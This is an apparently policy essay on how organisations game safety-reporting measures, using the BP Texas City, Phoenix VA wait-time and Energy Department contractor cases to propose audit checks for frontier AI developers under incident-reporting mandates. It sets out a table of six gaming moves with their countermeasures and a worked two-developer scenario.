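In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. The refinery had tied bonuses to low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. GAO cited the case in a 2012 report on such schemes. From a survey, it estimated that 22 per cent of American manufacturers rewarded workers for having few or no reported injuries, and that 14 per cent rewarded behaviour such as reporting near misses or suggesting improvements.

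Customers may be part of the reason, as they were for Network Rail's contractors. Among manufacturers whose prospective customers had asked for their injury rates, 38 per cent rewarded low counts, compared with 13 per cent of those whose prospective customers had not asked.

The evidence that these schemes suppress reports is weak. GAO found only two studies of their effect on reporting, and neither found one. Only one study covered rewards for low counts, and it relied on nurses' impressions of how often people in their workplaces reported injuries. Researchers can rarely see the medical records that would reveal unreported injuries. Several of the more than 50 experts and officials GAO interviewed thought that rewards for low counts could discourage reports, especially when a whole team loses its prize because one member gets hurt.

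A developer that gave a team a bonus for going a year without critical safety incidents would therefore be taking a risk that experts recognise but nobody has measured well.

### Waiting times at the Phoenix veterans' hospital

In 2014, whistleblowers alleged that a Phoenix hospital run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) for former soldiers was hiding how long patients waited. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) is one of the most thorough investigations of gamed hospital data. Investigators read more than a million emails and recalculated waits from patients' records.

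The director of the Phoenix VA hospital had set a "Wildly Important Goal" for quicker appointments. Using figures for August 2013, she claimed that half of new patients saw a primary care doctor within 14 days. Investigators sampled patients from the same month and estimated 16 per cent. They found about 1,400 veterans on the official waiting list and more than 3,500 others who were waiting but not on it. Nonprofit Quarterly's *IG Report Eviscerates VA over Phoenix* quotes an interim finding about 226 patients whose recorded wait averaged 24 days but whose real wait averaged 115.

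For new patients, most of the gap between claimed and real waits came from delays between the date a veteran requested and the date staff created the appointment. The director also claimed that 86 per cent of all primary care patients got an appointment within 7 days of the date they wanted, but the investigators estimated 59 per cent. That gap came mostly from the "desired date" that schedulers entered for each patient, because the computer counted the wait from that date. Of the 79 staff interviewed, 30 said they had used the wrong desired date, which produced a false wait of zero days. Eleven said they had "fixed" waits of more than 14 days, or been told to, by rebooking the same appointment with a later desired date. Another 28 described printouts of patient details that staff kept in their desks for days or weeks before booking anything. The date on which a frontier developer "discovered"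 an incident is open to similar manipulation, because California's 15-day deadline runs from it.

All three causes appear in the VA's records. The "fixed" appointments look like deliberate manipulation, at least by whoever gave the instructions. Managers and doctors also had a financial reason to respond to the target. The director received a raise and an award of $8,495, which the VA later took back, and doctors' performance pay depended partly on how soon they had an open slot. One doctor seemed to have slots free within a day or two despite a long backlog, and a senior colleague noticed that most of his 8 a.m. appointments were going unused.

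The best example of staff adapting on their own comes from Texas. A document published by the Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, describes a scheduler who learned in Austin to "zero out" waits by entering the first available date as the patient's desired date. After moving to San Antonio, he kept doing this without being told to because he assumed that managers there wanted it too, so a search of their emails would have found no order.

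The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) then sent teams to 731 of its facilities. Its *Access Audit* (2014) reports that 13 per cent of schedulers, including at least one in 76 per cent of facilities, said somebody had told them to enter a date other than the one the patient had asked for. Some of these instructions were legitimate, because a doctor's date could override the patient's, and the audit did not try to establish intent. It concluded that the 14-day target was unattainable with the number of doctors available. A developer that promised "no incidents" would likewise give its engineers a target they could not meet honestly.

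From February to May 2013, the average time to a new patient's third available appointment, a standard measure of access, fell from 111 days to 18. Schedulers had begun holding requests instead of booking them. By August the average was about 12 days, while about 1,200 veterans were on the electronic waiting list. Holding requests shortens the delay to the next free slot but lengthens the queue, so anyone who compared the two figures had reason to suspect gaming, even without interviews. An analyst at the hospital complained in July 2013 that it was unfair to call the result a success.

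### Surveys that employers run themselves

The evidence about coaching staff before surveys and inspections is thinner. The VA's audit teams picked their interviewees on the day of each visit, but this did not help much because every facility knew the auditors were coming. Some interviewees had received training on scheduling within the previous few days, and the VA warned that this might have changed their answers. The training may have been well meant, since many schedulers did not know the rules, but anyone who wanted to coach witnesses could have done the same thing.

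Employers can also get a flattering result by running a poor survey. After inspectors criticised the safety culture at one American nuclear weapons site, the Department of Energy reviewed others, using independent teams at some and asking contractors to assess themselves at the rest. GAO's *Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening* (2016) found that these evaluations may have overstated how free staff were to raise concerns. According to the official summary, GAO's *Department of Energy* (2016), the independent reviews were sound and found problems, while many of the self-assessments overstated openness, and some surveys had response rates of about 5 per cent. In the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say*, a GAO official said that contractors should not be assessing themselves. Neither GAO's account nor the Center's shows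 that the contractors intended to get a misleading result.

Even a well-run survey on a sensitive subject can give unstable answers. The VA's teams asked schedulers twice in the same interview whether they tracked requests outside the official system. Eight per cent said yes the first time and 7 per cent the second, but judging by the published agreement score, only about half of those who first said yes did so again a few minutes later. The VA had not tested the questions beforehand, so confusion may explain much of the inconsistency.

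### Six ways to game the measures

| Gaming move | Measures that look better | Trace it leaves | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding the count with trivial flags | Flags per 100 staff, near-miss ratio, time to closure | More flags, but fewer whose text mentions an escape or concealment | Pair the count with the share of logged events that staff flagged |
| Moving events across the near-miss line | Number of incidents, near-miss ratio | Labels that drop after the first entry, or a cluster just below the threshold | Keep the first label; have outsiders regrade a sample blind |
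| Choosing who answers a survey, and when | Speak-up scores | Gaps between the payroll and the invitation list; briefings just before the survey | Outside sampling, unannounced dates, interviews with leavers |
| Moving concerns to calls, disappearing messages or lawyers | Any audit of written records | Logged events with calls but no write-up; changed deletion settings; more withheld documents | Tamper-evident logs, counts of privileged documents, rewards for whistleblowers |
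| Narrowing an audit's scope | The audit's conclusion | Differences between what the auditor asked for and what it got | Publish both lists; set a minimum scope in law |
| Recognising test reports | Hotline tests | Planted reports get faster or fuller treatment than real ones | Few people in the know; compare the handling of real and planted reports |

#### Padding

Suppose staff record 60 flags a quarter. After a mandate, they stop writing down 20 of the more serious ones, and a competition with prizes brings in 40 trivial ones. The total rises to 80, the count of near misses goes up, and tickets close sooner because trivial problems are quick to fix. The share of logged events with a matching flag still falls, because trivial flags, such as a complaint about a confusing dashboard, match nothing in the logs and so can't replace the lost ones.

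Honest companies also want trivial flags, because people who have to judge whether a concern is important enough to report may say nothing. A large number of trivial flags is suspicious only if serious ones have all but stopped.

#### Reclassifying

A developer can easily defend downgrading any single ticket, so the auditor should look at many. Outside graders could read the original text of 100 tickets without seeing the company's labels. They will disagree with some labels, but if the company labelled honestly, they should raise about as many as they lower. If they raise ten and lower two, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 4 per cent of the time.

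The company might tell triage staff to give every ticket the lowest grade at the start, so that no grade is ever lowered. A search for changed grades would miss this, but blind regrading would still catch it.

#### Choosing the respondents

Excluding a few people can change a survey's result a great deal. Suppose a company has 200 staff, 20 of whom work on safety. If 60 per cent of the safety team and 10 per cent of everyone else say they leave things out of written concerns, the company's score is 15 per cent. If the company excludes the safety team on the grounds that it will be surveyed separately later, the score falls to 10 per cent.

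An outside body can prevent this by drawing the sample from the payroll. To make coaching harder, it could survey a small random group every month instead of everyone once a year, since nobody can keep staff briefed for a survey that might arrive any day. It would also help to ask staff whether anyone has advised them in the past month on how to answer questions about safety. The NRC tells its assessors to hold two focus groups, with different leaders, in each department that is large enough. If the groups' answers differ, one group may have been more guarded, but the comparison won't reveal this if managers briefed the whole department.

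#### Leaving the written record

Tamper-evident logs are a partial defence against the editing and deletion of messages. A computer calculates a short fingerprint of each entry, which changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. Each fingerprint also covers the one before it, so the entries form a chain. Every evening the company sends the latest fingerprint, but not the text, to an outside body. If anyone later changes or removes an earlier entry, an auditor who recalculates the chain will get a different result from the one the company sent.

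The log protects only what somebody wrote in the official system. It would not have helped in Phoenix, where the requests were on paper in people's desks. It also can't show whether a call was an ordinary conversation or a way to avoid putting something in writing. Former employees can often say which it was, if they feel free to talk.

Flagged concerns are harder for evaluators to follow once lawyers take them over, because the evaluators' contracts exclude privileged material. But a sudden rise in the number of concerns that lawyers take over would justify questions.

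Someone who knows about an unwritten practice may need a strong reason to disclose it. The SEC pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. The same percentage of California's maximum fine for a single violation would be at most $300,000, which could be less than the value of the stock an engineer would put at risk. But large rewards may encourage staff to take a concern straight to the government instead of to a colleague who could fix it quickly.

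#### Negotiating scope and spotting tests

An auditor's scope can shrink for legitimate reasons such as trade secrets, privacy or the auditor's limited time. The evidence of this is the list of things the auditor asked for and did not get, which usually stays in private correspondence. OpenAI's footnote about METR's broader proposal is a rare public example. Organisations can also drop their own checks. In May 2013, during the period investigators later examined, the VA waived that year's requirement that hospital directors certify compliance with its scheduling rules.

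The best sign that a developer can recognize planted reports is that it treats them differently from real ones. If planted concerns get a reply within a day and real ones of similar seriousness get one after six days, either the testers write unusually clear reports or somebody knows which reports are tests. Testers could rule out the first explanation by reusing the wording of real past reports with the details changed.

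### Two developers with the same flag count

Suppose two developers have the same figures for the six months before a reporting mandate. After the mandate, one runs an honest campaign to encourage flags. The other offers prizes for flags, labels two incidents as near misses, leaves its 30-person safety team out of the survey and sends awkward cases to its lawyers. Its staff have also learned to spot planted reports.

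| Measure | Both, before | Honest campaign, after | Gaming, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 200 | 260 | 260 |
| Near misses per reportable incident | 120 / 6 = 20 | 160 / 6 = 27 | 168 / 4 = 42 |
| Flags still open after 60 days | 20% | 15% | 12% |
| Staff who left something out for legal reasons | 60 of 300 (20%) | 51 of 300 (17%) | 38 of 270 (14%) |
| Planted reports that reached directors intact | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
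| Logged events that staff had flagged | 60 of 120 | 74 of 120 | 40 of 120 |
| Sampled tickets that lost a key fact without evidence | 3 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 11 of 60 |
| Flags whose investigation moved to the lawyers | 10 of 200 (5%) | 18 of 260 (7%) | 31 of 260 (12%) |
| Leavers who say a manager asked them to phone instead of writing | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Disclosures to outside bodies | 0 | 1 | 2 |

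The gaming company does at least as well as the honest one on the top five rows, and a regulator who saw only those would judge it the better of the two. The next four rows use raw logs, original text, a count of withheld cases and information from former employees. In each, the gaming company has got worse by more than chance would normally produce (z between 2.2 and 2.6). The two outside disclosures are too few to support a conclusion.

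Most of the survey's apparent improvement, from 20 to 14 per cent, disappears when the auditor accounts for who took part. Suppose 18 of the 60 people who admitted leaving something out before the mandate were in the safety team. Without that team, the earlier figure would have been 42 of 270, or 16 per cent, so the improvement would be only two points.

These figures would justify an investigation but would not prove filtering. The new law gave lawyers more work, and the many new engineers might have flagged fewer events because they were inexperienced. The facts lost from 11 tickets are the hardest to explain innocently, so the investigators should start there.

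### False alarms, surveillance and the cost of checking

An honest developer that triggers a false alarm may face headlines, a fall in its share price or a subpoena. With six measures tested every quarter, five honest developers would together trigger about six false alarms a year, and half of those alarms would point towards filtering.

Requiring two paired measures to both move in the suspicious direction at the same time would nearly eliminate false alarms if the measures were independent, but one reorganisation can disturb both. The rule also misses more real cases than one measure alone would. If each measure had a 50% chance of detecting filtering, two independent measures would both detect it only 25% of the time.

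The checks behind the scenario take fairly little staff time, about 200 hours every six months, or five weeks' work for one person. This assumes an hour for each logged event, half an hour for each of two readers per ticket, and an hour for each person who leaves. Preparing the records and arguing about access would add to the total.

Surveillance of staff could be the larger harm. Detecting concerns that staff raise by phone instead of in writing requires some record of calls, and engineers who know that outsiders may read every message have a new reason to avoid writing them. A permanent log also preserves evidence for anyone who sues, which adds to the legal department's worries. Auditors can limit the harm by looking only at the hours after a logged event, checking whether a call took place but not what anyone said, and staying out of private messages. The anonymous channel needs stronger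 protection, because a log precise enough to show that a report was deleted might also reveal who sent it.

### Should bad numbers carry a penalty?

The scheme tests whether legal consequences make people less candid. If a regulator fines companies for a low capture rate or poor survey results, those numbers will carry legal consequences too, and companies will start to filter them. The Phoenix VA case shows the risk, because pay depended on reported wait times and staff controlled the dates used to calculate them. After the interim report, the VA's acting secretary removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts.

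A developer can easily ignore a bad score from a body with no powers. A regional VA office reported in January 2012, and again in May 2013, that the Phoenix VA was breaking the scheduling rules, and investigators found that it still was. GAO recommended in 2016 that the Energy Department set up independent measurement of contractors' willingness to raise concerns. Nearly eight years later, Senator Chuck Grassley pointed out that the recommendation was still open. Britain's rail regulator watched Network Rail's ratio fall for two years before anyone asked why.

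Both arguments are partly right, and a regulator can address much of each by punishing companies for interfering with records rather than for poor results. It could fine a company for deleting original flags, changing logging settings without notice or refusing a sample, but only ask questions about a low capture rate. OSHA tried a version of this during a drive to check injury logs. Its inspectors could treat missing entries as wilful, with a higher penalty, if they concluded that an incentive scheme had contributed. The idea was sensible, but the guidance did not explain how to make that judgement, and according to GAO one OSHA office said a scheme would make no difference to the penalty. OSHA also barred firms in its main voluntary programme from rewarding low injury counts, but one regional office estimated that almost 20 per cent of its participants still did.

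Developers also want to avoid questions from a regulator, so they would still have some reason to game the numbers that trigger them. Random audits would weaken that incentive. If the regulator chose one of five developers at random each quarter, whatever its figures, each would have a 59 per cent chance of at least one audit a year, and good numbers would no longer exempt a developer. OSHA's voluntary programme, by contrast, exempts firms with good safety systems and relatively low injury rates from routine inspections.

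A regulator can promise to limit only its own penalties. California's complaint against OpenAI relies on a count of more than 80 incidents that the company supplied, and no agency's policy would stop a private plaintiff from requesting a developer's capture rate. Only a statute could keep the measures out of court, but it would also deprive injured people of evidence, so a legislature would have to decide whether better safety data are worth that loss.
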